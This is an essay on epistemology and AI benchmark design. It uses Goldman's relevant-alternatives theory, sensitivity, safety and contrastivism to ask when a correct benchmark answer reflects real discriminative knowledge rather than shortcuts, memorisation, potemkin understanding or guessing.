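# Whether benchmark success shows discriminative knowledge in language and vision models

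## Knowing an answer and getting it right by luck

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an artificial intelligence model can do. Researchers test language models, which take in and produce text, on medicine, law, mathematics and many other subjects. The vision models discussed here answer questions about images, and their benchmarks pair each question with a picture. The score is usually the share of questions the model answered correctly. A model can reach a correct answer in several ways, some of which have little to do with knowing the subject, but most readers take a high score to mean that the model knows it.

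Suppose a biology test asks which of these animals lays eggs, and the options are an otter, a bat, a hedgehog, and "the platypus, a semi-aquatic mammal of eastern Australia". One model picks the platypus because it can distinguish mammals that lay eggs from those that do not. Another picks it because it is the longest option, and the test-writer tended to describe right answers more fully than wrong ones (distractors). Both models get the point. If the test-writer instead leaves the platypus without a description and lists "the otter, a semi-aquatic mammal of rivers and coasts", the first model still picks the platypus, but the second switches to the otter.

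The model that stays with the platypus has discriminative knowledge, which means it is right because it can distinguish the case where its answer is true from the relevant cases where that answer would be false. The other model gave a lucky correct answer, meaning one that does not come from such an ability. A lucky answer need not be random. The model may pick the longest option every time and score very well on this test. It used length as a shortcut, a cue that lets a model predict the right answer on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure.

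### Barns, twins and a dachshund

This way of thinking about knowledge comes from Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) and grew out of an argument about luck. Until 1963 most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, held that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then produced counterexamples. In one of them, as Mylan Engel retells it in *Epistemic Luck*, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. She infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though she has no idea where Brown is. Jones has sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet hardly any epistemologist would say that she knows it.

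Goldman's own example involves no inference. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what they pass: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. The barn is real and in full view, Henry's eyesight is excellent, and most people would say he knows that it is a barn. But Henry is unaware that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has only just driven in and has not passed any of them yet, but if one had stood in the real barn's place, he would have called it a barn too. Goldman expects that a reader who learns this will no longer want to say that Henry knows.

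Henry's evidence is the same in both versions of the story, so justification cannot account for the change of verdict. Nor can causation, on which Goldman had built an earlier theory, since the real barn causes the belief either way. What differs is which false possibilities we have to take seriously. It was always possible that the thing by the road was a façade, and the façades in the district make that possibility relevant. Goldman's condition comes to this:

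> S knows that p only if S can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant situation in which p is false.

S is the potential knower, and p is any statement. A relevant alternative is a false possibility that S must be able to rule out to count as knowing. Far-fetched possibilities, such as Descartes's demon who makes a false world appear to us, don't count as relevant, because otherwise nobody would know anything about the world around them. Goldman declined to settle which possibilities are relevant, so anyone who uses his condition in a test has to decide that for the test.

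Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her for Judy, but her identical twin, Trudy, might well have been there instead. Whether Sam meets Goldman's condition for knowing that he is looking at Judy depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened: if the person in front of Sam were Trudy, he would believe she was Judy. If that is true, Sam does not know that he is looking at Judy. If it is false, and he would not make the same mistake in any other relevant alternative, he may know it, even if he has no idea which features he recognizes her by.

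The bare counterfactual is too strict, however, and Goldman corrects it using an example. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves frequent the field, and Oscar tends to mistake wolves for dogs. There is therefore a relevant situation in which he would wrongly believe "that is a dog", yet it would be absurd to conclude that he cannot tell that a dachshund is a dog. A wolf would produce his belief through a quite different appearance, and an alternative takes away his knowledge only if it looks the same to him in every respect that plays a part in forming the belief. Likewise, a model that mislabels wolves has a fault, but this discredits its answers about dachshunds only if it reaches both answers from the same features.

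Trudy could fool Sam even if his eyes registered a difference between her and Judy. Her eyebrows might have a different shape, for example, but eyebrow shape might not be part of his idea of Judy. Goldman therefore treats a perceiver as having two parts, one that builds an experience from what reaches the senses and one that forms a belief from that experience. Either part can lose the distinction. A vision model can fail in the same two places. The part that turns the picture into numbers may drop the detail, or the part that composes the answer may not use it.

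Goldman's most awkward case is also the closest to a shortcut. Sam hits his head in a fall and, without realising it, begins to take someone for Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. Judy happens to develop such a mole the same day. Sam can now tell her from her twin, Trudy, but only by accident. Goldman doubts that this amounts to knowledge and adds a last condition, that the tendency to form the belief must have "an appropriate genesis", though he admits he cannot say what makes a genesis appropriate. He also considers replying that Trudy with a mole might count as a relevant alternative. That reply is more useful for benchmarks, since a tester can seldom reconstruct how a model acquired a habit but can easily write an item in which the otter gets the long description.

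None of this requires the knower to have reasons it could state. Goldman notes that it is tempting to say a door with an electric eye "knows" you are coming, though it would be odd to say the door has adequate evidence. He explains the temptation by the door's reliable mechanism for detecting whether something is there. He means this as a metaphor, not as proof that machines literally know things, but it shows that one can test how well a machine tells cases apart without first deciding whether it understands anything.

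Discriminative knowledge is unrelated to the machine learning term "discriminative model". A discriminative model learns the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x), as a spam filter might, while a generative model learns the distribution of the data, p(x) or p(x, y), and can produce new examples. These terms describe what a model learns to compute, whereas discriminative knowledge concerns whether a model's answers depend on the truth. A language model that generates text can have discriminative knowledge, and an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them lacks it, although the classifier is a discriminative model.

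### Sensitivity and safety

Two other conditions compete with Goldman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* traces one of them, sensitivity, to Robert Nozick in 1981:

> ¬p □→ ¬B(p)

If p were false, S would not believe p. The arrow with the box stands for "if it were so that ..., it would be so that ...", and B(p) for "S believes p". Ernest Sosa proposed the other condition, safety, in 1999, and Duncan Pritchard built a general theory of luck on it. In the version most useful for testing, with M as the method by which S actually arrived at the belief, it reads:

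> for every nearby situation w and every statement q: if S comes to believe q by M in w, then q is true in w

More loosely, S could not easily have been wrong by the same method. Nozick also had to hold the method fixed. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because what matters is what she would have believed by looking at him.

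If a façade would have stood in place of Henry's barn, his belief fails all three conditions for knowledge. The results differ in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Saul Kripke, in which the spot is unsuitable for a façade and would have been an empty field without the barn. Henry would not have believed he was seeing a barn there, so his belief is sensitive, and the sensitivity condition gives no reason to deny that he knows. His belief is still unsafe, because he could easily have looked at a façade a little further on. It also fails Goldman's condition, provided that the façade still counts as relevant.

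In Kripke's variant, all the façades are green, all the real barns are red, and Henry does not know that colour distinguishes them. His belief that he sees a red barn is now sensitive, because no façade could have produced it, while his belief that he sees a barn is not. Yet he is no better at recognising red barns than at recognising barns. Safety has the same problem if we consider only situations in which he holds the same belief. The version above avoids this by counting every belief that his way of looking would have produced, including the false ones he would form in front of green façades.

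The choice of condition matters a good deal for mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that Nozick conceded sensitivity cannot be used for necessary truths, because there is no situation in which they are false. For example, it makes no sense to ask what a model would have answered if 17 times 24 were not 408. But we can ask whether the procedure that produced 408 also gives the right product for 17 times 26, which a coin toss or a memorised string will not do.

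Sensitivity and safety both face objections. Engel describes Jonathan Vogel's counterexample to sensitivity, a golf tournament with seventy-two players. I know that they will not all score a hole-in-one on the same difficult hole in the first round. If they did, I would still have believed beforehand that they would not, so my belief is insensitive and yet I know. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement, partly because of such cases. Safety runs into trouble if we relax it to require only that a belief be true in most nearby situations. The holder of a lottery ticket would then know before the draw that the ticket will lose, which many epistemologists deny. A vision model that answers "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of a banana is in much the same position as the ticket-holder. It will nearly always be right without using the picture, so a tester has to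 show it a green banana to expose the problem.

### Whether Henry knows after all

Philosophers disagree about Goldman's verdict. *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing* (García Rodríguez, 2018) lists Pritchard, Greco and Millar among those who deny that Henry knows, and Hetherington, Lycan and Turri among those who say he does, with Sosa in both groups.

People outside philosophy tend to grant knowledge to someone who correctly identifies a real object among fakes. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, approached 234 people in the streets and parks of New Jersey and New York with a story about Gerald, who drives through an area where townspeople have put up house façades after a tornado. He correctly identifies a cow and a real house. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), the 169 people who passed the comprehension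 questions rated his knowledge of the cow at 5.05 or 5.19 on average, depending on the version of the story. Their average for the house was 4.11 when he had not yet passed any façades and 4.51 when he had passed many. The façades lowered the ratings somewhat but left them above the midpoint of 3, and having passed many fakes made no detectable difference. Age did make a difference, with people over thirty averaging 3.64 for the house and younger people 4.89.

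García Rodríguez explains much of the disagreement about Henry by distinguishing two abilities. "Telling barns from non-barns" can mean telling them from cows, tractors and silos, or from all of those and façades too. Henry has only the narrower ability, and people who disagree about him may have different abilities in mind. This distinction is useful for interpreting benchmarks because we can state which alternatives a model can and cannot tell from the right answer without having to decide what "know" means.

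### Five kinds of lucky correct answer

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. Engel gives the case of a bank teller who glances up just as a robber's mask slips and recognises the bank's president. She was lucky to get the evidence, but given that evidence she was not lucky to be right, and she knows who robbed the bank. Luck undermines knowledge when the belief is true by luck even given the evidence, which Engel calls "veritic luck". A model whose training data happened to include a good textbook is in the teller's position. The luck that matters for benchmarks comes later. A model may be lucky to reach the right answer from the information it has, or its answers may happen to be right on the cases the test includes.

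The simplest way to get an answer right by luck is to guess. In Engel's example, someone guesses that "C" is the right answer to a multiple-choice question and is correct. On a test with four options per question, random guessing is right a quarter of the time on average, and this expected score is called the test's chance level.

A leaked cue is something in the item that gives the answer away, like the long description of the platypus. Unlike guessing, leaked cues can produce correct answers throughout a benchmark, so a score far above chance does not rule them out.

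A remembered answer is one the model saw with the test item during training. Remembering the answer to a factual question counts as knowing it, as when someone remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. But many items test whether a model can work something out, and a remembered solution is no evidence that it can. If a number in the problem is changed, the model may still give the old answer.

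A test may also never present the confusable case. The model then answers through a real ability, as Henry does, but the ability is narrower than the score suggests. García Rodríguez imagines an art history student, Diego, who wants a place on a course about the great Spanish painters. The entrance exam requires him to tell works by Velázquez from works by Goya and Murillo, and he passes easily. His ability is adequate for sorting the three painters, but the exam doesn't show whether he could tell a Velázquez from a skilled imitation. That would matter if a dealer in old paintings hired him on the strength of the exam.

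Finally, errors can cancel out. Asked for 15 per cent of 80, a model might correctly calculate 10 per cent as 8, wrongly calculate the remaining 5 per cent as 3 instead of 4, and then wrongly add 8 and 3 to get 12, which is the correct answer. Linda Zagzebski describes a judge who reasons impeccably from fabricated evidence and condemns the wrong man, but someone has secretly swapped the accused for the real killer, so the right person is sentenced. A marker who looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish such cases from sound work.

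### What "belief" can mean for a model

Goldman, Nozick and Sosa all write about what a subject S believes, and it is not obvious that a language model believes anything. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) uses a thin sense of belief that requires no view about machine minds. In this sense, a model believes p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the other values p could take. The confidence must be relative because a language model gives a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. By this definition, a model that selects option B at 26 per cent, with the other three options close behind, has answered without believing its answer.

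They also define a much stricter sort of belief, under which the model must believe p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that implies that p is false. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024 and that is far weaker than those of 2026. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have hair or fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that a platypus is not a mammal, so by the strict standard the model did not believe that it is one. This is an illustration with a handful of questions, and the result reflects the strictness of the standard as much as it reflects the model. Many people would give the same four answers, and we would still want to say that they know a platypus is a mammal.

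True strict belief is one of five definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapt from philosophy. Another is justified true belief, which they credit to Nozick, although he is better known for sensitivity. A third requires that the belief come from an intellectual virtue, which for a model they translate as a cause "motivated only by truthfulness". Under a fourth, pragmatic definition, a known statement is one that leads to further correct predictions about relevant matters. The fifth treats knowledge as basic and not open to analysis, so that a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains.

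They put these definitions to 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular, with 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists agreeing. The definition of knowledge as something basic was the least popular, and 84 per cent of the philosophers disagreed with it. Asked whether current language models know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers answered no and 11 per cent yes, while 31 per cent of the computer scientists answered no and 34 per cent yes. More people in both groups said that such models could know things in principle. The answers date from 2024 and concern the models of that time. They are better evidence of how far the two professions differ over the word "know" than of what any model can do.

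None of the five definitions includes Goldman's requirement about relevant alternatives. The thin sense of belief comes close because it compares p with its rivals, but that comparison is not enough. Sam may be wholly confident that he is looking at Judy and not Trudy, even though he would be just as confident if Trudy were standing there. With a model, too, we have to check whether its confidence would shift to the rival answer in a case where that answer is true.

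## Choosing the false alternatives a test must include

To check whether a model would switch to a rival answer if the rival were true, a tester must first decide which rivals to try. Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, gives the example of Mikey, who can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi. If we hand him a Coke, he can correctly answer whether it is Coke or Sprite, but he can only guess whether it is Coke or Pepsi. We can't say whether he knows he is drinking Coke until we say which drinks he must be able to tell it from.

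A benchmark score measures how often a model chose the right answer over the particular wrong answers in the test. A tester who concludes from the score that the model knows the subject is assuming that the test included the wrong answers that matter.

### Who decides what is relevant

Goldman describes two views of which alternatives a person must rule out to know something. On the first, the meaning of "know" includes rules that determine a single set of relevant alternatives from a full description of the person's circumstances. These rules give a correct answer even in awkward cases, such as whether Henry must rule out a barn façade when the only façades are in Sweden, or when Sweden once had a single façade and has none now. On the second view, psychological habits rather than rules determine which alternatives people consider. People tend to take an alternative seriously if it is likely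 in the circumstances or similar to what is actually there. Recent conversation also influences them, so a student who has just had a class on Descartes's demon may take that possibility seriously for a while. On this view, a claim to knowledge stays somewhat vague until the speaker specifies the alternatives. Goldman finds the second view attractive but remains officially neutral.

A tester can also remain neutral on whether circumstances fix the set of alternatives. If they do, she has to describe the circumstances in which people will use the model. If they don't, she has to specify the set herself. In both cases, she should list the alternatives when she reports the result.

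Six years before Goldman's paper, Fred Dretske defined a relevant alternative in *Epistemic Operators* (1970) as one that "might have been realized in the existing circumstances" had things not been as they are. In his example, a father at the zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells his son that they are zebras. Most of us would say he knows this. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised, but he has done nothing to check for disguised mules, which would look the same to him. Dretske concludes that the father knows the animals are zebras but does not know that they are not disguised mules. Stine (1976), who uses a painted mule in her version, agrees that we know the animal is a zebra, because in an honest zoo a painted mule is not a relevant hypothesis.

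To keep his conclusion, Dretske had to reject closure, the widely accepted principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second thing follows from it, also knows the second. He also admitted that his definition of relevance was not very illuminating. A tester can still use it to choose false alternatives by considering where people will use the model. An app that names animals for zoo visitors need not recognise painted mules unless zoos start displaying them.

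### Knowing one thing rather than another

Schaffer goes further and builds the alternative into knowledge itself. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a relation between a person and a proposition. On Schaffer's view, contrastivism, it relates three things:

> K(s, p, q): s knows that p rather than q.

Mikey can know that a drink is Coke rather than Sprite without knowing that it is Coke rather than Pepsi. In that case, there is no further question of whether he simply knows that it is Coke. Schaffer treats inquiry as a series of multiple-choice questions and measures a person's progress by which ones they can answer. A careful benchmark report would record roughly the same thing for a model.

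There is some evidence that people's judgments of whether someone knows a given fact depend on the alternatives it is contrasted with. Schaffer and Knobe (2012), in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed*, told participants about Peter, who forced open a jeweller's safe and stole the rubies inside. The detective, Mary, has his fingerprints and a video of him opening the safe, but no information about what he took. On a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"), participants gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that Mary knows that Peter rather than anyone else stole the rubies. Other participants gave an average of 3.1 to the statement that she knows that Peter stole the rubies rather than anything else. The gap was wider between "Mary knows who stole the rubies" (4.91) and "Mary knows what Peter stole" (2.62).

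*From contrastivism back to contextualism* (2023) argues that the linguistic evidence about the word "know" fits contextualism better than contrastivism. Contextualism is the view that what "know" expresses changes with the speaker's context. A tester can write "rather than" in her reports without choosing between the two theories.

An objection to contrastivism is more useful to her. Baumann (2017), in *Epistemic Contrastivism*, attributes it to Kelly Becker, who called it the problem of "lucky questions". Someone driving through the district of barn façades happens to look at a real barn. If we ask whether it is a barn or a farmhouse, he answers correctly, and the contrastivist seems to have to say that he knows. Yet he is right only because nobody asked about façades. A contrastivist can reply that the driver does know that it is a barn rather than a farmhouse, but not that it is a barn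 rather than a façade.

Many multiple-choice questions are easy because their distractors are weak, and the score doesn't show this. Baumann mentions a related complaint, that someone with next to no idea about Mongolia could know that its capital is Ulan Bator rather than Vatican City. Suppose a geography benchmark asks for the capital of Mongolia and offers Ulan Bator, Vatican City, Lima and Paris. A model that can place the last three elsewhere earns the point. It would earn the same point for choosing Ulan Bator over Astana, Bishkek and Hohhot, the capital of the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, though this takes much more knowledge of Asia. The contrastivist can again reply that the model that passed the easy item does know something, and that the mistake is to report the result without saying which alternatives the model ruled out.

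The list of options also gives candidates information. An exam candidate who trusts that one of the options is right can reach "Ulan Bator" by elimination without ever having connected the city with Mongolia. Schaffer replies to this kind of worry that a person need not be aware of the question or trust whoever poses it. That reply may work for a driver identifying a barn, but exam candidates are aware of the question and do trust it. A tester can block elimination by including some items for which "none of these" is the correct answer.

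### Four grounds for including an alternative

Suppose a company wants to test an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs, and most users hope they have found field mushrooms, which are edible. The company can't test the app on every object that isn't a field mushroom, so it has to choose which ones to include.

One reason to include a false alternative is that users are likely to encounter it. The yellow-stainer, which causes stomach upsets, is common in the same sort of grass as the field mushroom, so users will photograph it often and the test should include it. The company can estimate how often each species appears by sampling the photographs users send. But choosing by frequency alone makes the test too easy, because many common mushrooms look nothing like a field mushroom.

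Choosing false alternatives that resemble the truth corrects for this. A yellow-stainer and a young destroying angel both have white caps, while the red fly agaric would fool hardly anyone. But the alternatives must resemble the truth in the features the app relies on, as Oscar's trouble with wolves showed. The tester may not know what those features are, so her own sense of what looks similar is only a first guess at which alternatives will be hard for the model.

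The destroying angel is fairly rare, so a test that followed frequency might contain none, but it belongs in the test because eating one is often fatal. Several philosophers have held that the stakes affect whether someone knows something, but the surveys that Schaffer and Knobe review found little sign of this in ordinary judgements. In one of them, by May and colleagues, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Hannah knows that her bank will be open on Saturday. The average rating was 5.33 when little depended on it and 5.07 when a lot did. When the story also mentioned that banks sometimes change their hours, the averages were 5.30 and 4.60. The danger of a mistake is therefore a reason to test an alternative, and to demand a very low error rate on it before releasing the app, but it is a poor reason for saying that the app has less knowledge.

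The last reason to include a false alternative is that the model is known to mistake it for the right answer. If an earlier version of the app labelled golf balls in long grass as field mushrooms, the test should include golf balls, even though no one would think to include them in an exam for human mushroom-pickers. Such a test is harder for that model than for any other, so it is better for measuring whether the model has improved than for finding which model is best.

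These grounds often conflict, so the company should publish a result for each alternative as well as the average. If five photographs in a test of 1,000 show a destroying angel and the app labels all five edible, it can still score 99.5 per cent overall.

### Evidence that favours and evidence that discriminates

The app might also identify most destroying angels correctly, or at least seldom be wrong about white mushrooms, by relying mostly on where a photograph was taken rather than on what the mushroom looks like. Phones often record the location, which is a good guide because field mushrooms grow in pasture and destroying angels in woodland.

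Carter and Pritchard (2016), in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*, distinguish discriminating support from favouring support to defend closure against Dretske's zebra case. They imagine Zula, an ordinary visitor, in front of the zebra pen. A zoologist beside her could see at a glance that the animal is not a disguised mule, and so has discriminating support for believing this. A disguised mule would look just the same to Zula, but she knows that such a fraud would be costly, pointless and easy to detect, and that the zoo's owner would face penalties. This knowledge gives her favouring support, because it makes a zebra far more probable than a disguised mule. Carter and Pritchard hold that this is enough for her to know that the animal is not a disguised mule, in which case closure survives.

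A perceiver must be able to discriminate what she sees from any alternative that might plausibly occur where she is. These alternatives include elephants in an ordinary zoo, and would include disguised mules in a fraudulent one. Favouring support is enough only for remoter possibilities that have come to her attention, or should have, and it must fit the reason for raising the possibility. If a zoo employee tells Zula that the animal is a mule, general reflections on the economics of zoos may no longer be enough.

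The location of a photograph gives the mushroom app favouring support. That might be good enough in the middle of a large pasture. At the edge of a wood, a destroying angel might well be growing, so the app has to discriminate by the white gills and the sac at the base of the stem. A tester can find out which kind of support the app has by keeping the location fixed and changing the mushroom. If the answer stays the same, the app was relying on the location.

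A person can also have evidence that discriminates between two alternatives and be unable to use it. Carter and Pritchard discuss a case of Schaffer's in which a professor shows a student a goldfinch and asks whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. The student sees that its wings are black, which rules out a canary, but he is unaware that black wings indicate a goldfinch, so he says that he doesn't know.

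### When the truth could not have been false

In arithmetic, a test cannot keep the setting fixed and change the truth, because 17 × 24 is always 408. Baumann raises a similar objection to contrastivism. He asks what someone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows it rather than, and argues that "rather than not 4" adds nothing. He suggests that contrastivism may suit only kinds of knowledge that rest on telling things apart, such as perception.

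A test-writer can list wrong answers beside the correct product, 408, but rejecting them may show very little. A candidate can reject 409 without multiplying, since a multiple of an even number is even. The test-writer learns more by asking other questions that require the same method, and by treating the relevant alternatives as faulty methods that might have produced the right answer.

A test needs questions on which the sound method and the faulty ones give different answers, so whoever writes it must have some idea of what the faulty methods are. Suppose a pupil multiplies column by column but never carries. She correctly gets 156 for 12 × 13 and 294 for 21 × 14, because neither calculation requires carrying. For 17 × 24, she works out 7 × 4 = 28, writes the 8 and forgets the 2, so her first row is 48 instead of 68. Her second row is 240 instead of 340, and her total is 288 instead of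 408. She would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the first two, however many it included.

### Potemkin understanding

Teachers do have such an idea about their pupils. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to explain why exams work for people and when they work for models.

They start with a concept, such as the haiku, and the set X of all strings relevant to it, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns each string in X either 1, for a valid use of the concept, or 0, for an invalid one. Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct, but people may have others. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will misjudge poems in a predictable way. F_h is the set of all interpretations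 that people can have, including f*.

Nobody can check a person's judgement on every string in X. But F_h is small, since people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can therefore be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone:

A keystone set is a minimal set of strings S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on every string in S is equal to f*.

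A person who judges every string in S correctly must have the correct interpretation, because every human misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong judgment. The table illustrates this with a made-up example of three poems and only two human misunderstandings. It shows whether each poem is a haiku under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5, no numerals | 5-8-5, no numerals | 5-7-5, with a numeral |
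|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Human error: 5-8-5 | no | yes | no |
| Human error: any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Model's error: 5-7-5 without numerals | yes | no | no |

The poem in the middle column is a keystone by itself. A person who rejects it makes neither of the two human errors, and if people make no other errors, that person understands what a haiku is. The model also rejects it, but then misjudges a poem that mentions "7 swans". Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. They took the name from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like prosperous settlements.

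Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones written for people are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough that people could have every misunderstanding that models can have, and for a particular exam, it is enough that no model's misunderstanding would let it answer every question correctly. In Goldman's terms, the misunderstandings are the relevant alternatives. An exam for people rules out the human ones, but we have to find out whether it rules out a model's. Even if it does not, a model that scores 95 per cent on a sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on another sample from the same source, though it may not be able to do the other things that a person with that score could do.

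### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often models that define a concept correctly fail to use it. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, then classified examples as genuine or not, generated an example under constraints, and edited an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one exchange, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then answered correctly that the word did not rhyme.

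The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When the definition was correct, the overall failure rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The first of these numbers, 0.55, is twice the share of examples the models misclassified. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that guessing at random, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 per cent of the examples and got 72.5 per cent right, although a reader who took 0.55 as the plain error rate would think they did worse than chance. The other two rates are not doubled, so on those tasks the models failed four times in ten.

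Mancoridis and colleagues also tested the consistency of nine models. Each model wrote five genuine and five false examples of every concept and later judged them in a separate query. The overall incoherence score was 0.22, again a doubled figure, so in about 11 per cent of cases a model wrote an example as genuine and later judged it false, or the reverse. The rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for o3-mini to 32 per cent for GPT-4o. This suggests that at least some of the errors were lapses in applying a concept rather than consistent use of a wrong one.

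In a further test, models wrote and answered new questions related to benchmark questions they had got right. They then graded these answers, along with versions into which they had been told to insert a subtle error. In about 31 per cent of cases (0.62 before halving), the grade was not the expected one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because two mistakes can hide each other. But it is not a true lower bound, because the test can also count correct grades as failures. If a model tries to insert an error and fails, its grade of "correct" counts against it even though the grade is right. The measure is also broad. In the paper's own example, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It then disagreed with this answer when grading it, and the disagreement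 counts as a potemkin.

### How much the failure rates show

According to the theory, no human who passes the keystone would fail in these ways, so the obvious comparison is with people who can define the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how such people do on the tasks. They give examples of mistakes that people would not make, but they chose these by hand. Many students can recite the definition of a Shakespearean sonnet but would still miss a fault in the metre. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a single definition may be too little, and in a supplementary analysis they enlarged the keystone to include correct classifications. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. This addresses the concern about relying on one question, but not the lack of a human comparison group.

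Some tasks also require more than understanding the concept. An outcome in a game is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. To show it could use this idea, a model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and, in some versions, no repeated numbers. A person who fully understood the idea could still fail this task if given only one attempt. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task that counted towards their rates, but each had at most nine such tasks.

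The answer key for psychological biases is also doubtful, because it rests on judgments that experts may dispute. Three psychologists read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether each writer showed a given bias. A two-to-one vote was enough to set the correct answer. The models' error rates in classifying these posts ranged from 31 to 41 per cent, compared with 9 to about 27 per cent in game theory, where answers can be checked by calculation. Some of the models' errors on biases may therefore come from hard cases on which experts would also disagree.

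The study's failure rates may be out of date, but the condition for a valid exam does not depend on them. The models tested are far weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer ones.

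## Discounting chance and unreliable success

Even when a test includes suitable false alternatives, some points come from luck. To account for this, a tester can estimate how many points a model gained by guessing, reward it for answering "I don't know", or ask it the same question again.

### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a test with four options per question. Assume that it either knows an answer or picks an option blindly. If it knows the answers to a share k of the questions, it guesses on the remaining 1 − k and gets a quarter of those right:

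> 0.70 = k + (1 − k)/4

This gives k = 0.60. The model knew 60 per cent of the answers and guessed the other 40 per cent, and a quarter of its guesses, or 10 per cent of the test, were right. So 10 of its 70 points came from luck, which is one correct answer in seven. For a score s on questions with n options, the formula is:

> k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Correcting for chance turns a chance-level score into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. An examiner gets the same result by deducting 1/(n − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where n is the number of options. Here, with four options, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones give 70 − 30/3 = 60 points.

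If every question has the same number of options, the correction can't change which model comes first, but it does change the gaps between scores. With four options, scores of 70 and 40 per cent become 60 and 20. The correction matters more when a benchmark mixes formats. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, includes some items with a chance level of 1/2 and others with a chance level of 1/4. A raw score of 0.5 corrects to 0 on the former and to about 0.33 on the latter. *MuseBench* (2026), which covers audiovisual art, corrects each question separately because the number of options varies. Both benchmarks allow negative scores, so a model that does worse than chance scores below zero.

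Chance level is only the average score from guessing. On 100 four-option questions, a blind guesser will usually score between 17 and 33 per cent, so a score of 30 per cent is no evidence of knowledge. On 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 22 to 28 per cent, and a score of 30 per cent would be hard to attribute to guessing.

### When a model half knows the answer

Few models or people fit the assumption that they either know an answer or guess blindly. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of the answers on a four-option test, and on every other question it rules out two distractors and guesses at random between the remaining options. On average it scores 40 + 30 = 70 per cent, and three in seven of its correct answers are lucky. Another model knows 70 per cent of the answers and chooses a tempting distractor on every other question, so it also scores 70 per cent, but without luck. The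 correction gives 60 per cent for both, so it can underestimate or overestimate luck.

The coin-tossing model has some knowledge even when it guesses. If it can rule out Bishkek and Hohhot as the capital of Mongolia but not Astana, then in Schaffer's terms it knows that the capital is Ulan Bator rather than Bishkek, but can only guess that it is Ulan Bator rather than Astana. A test can give credit for this partial knowledge by asking which options are wrong. Under elimination scoring, which educational researchers proposed in 1956, a candidate's score is the fraction of wrong options it strikes out, or zero if it strikes out the right answer. The model would get two-thirds of a point for the Mongolia question.

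*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares this and other marking schemes from education on 31 language models, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Elimination scoring changed the models' ranking more than rewording the instructions did, which suggests that it measures something accuracy leaves out. Deducting 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong answer, while allowing models to abstain, left the ranking close to the one by accuracy. We should expect this when models seldom abstain, as on the two easier benchmarks, because the penalty then amounts to the correction for guessing.

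### Rewarding a model for saying that it doesn't know

The correction estimates how many correct answers were guesses, but it can't identify them. There would be fewer guesses if models answered only when fairly sure, but most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. When a correct answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only raise the score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

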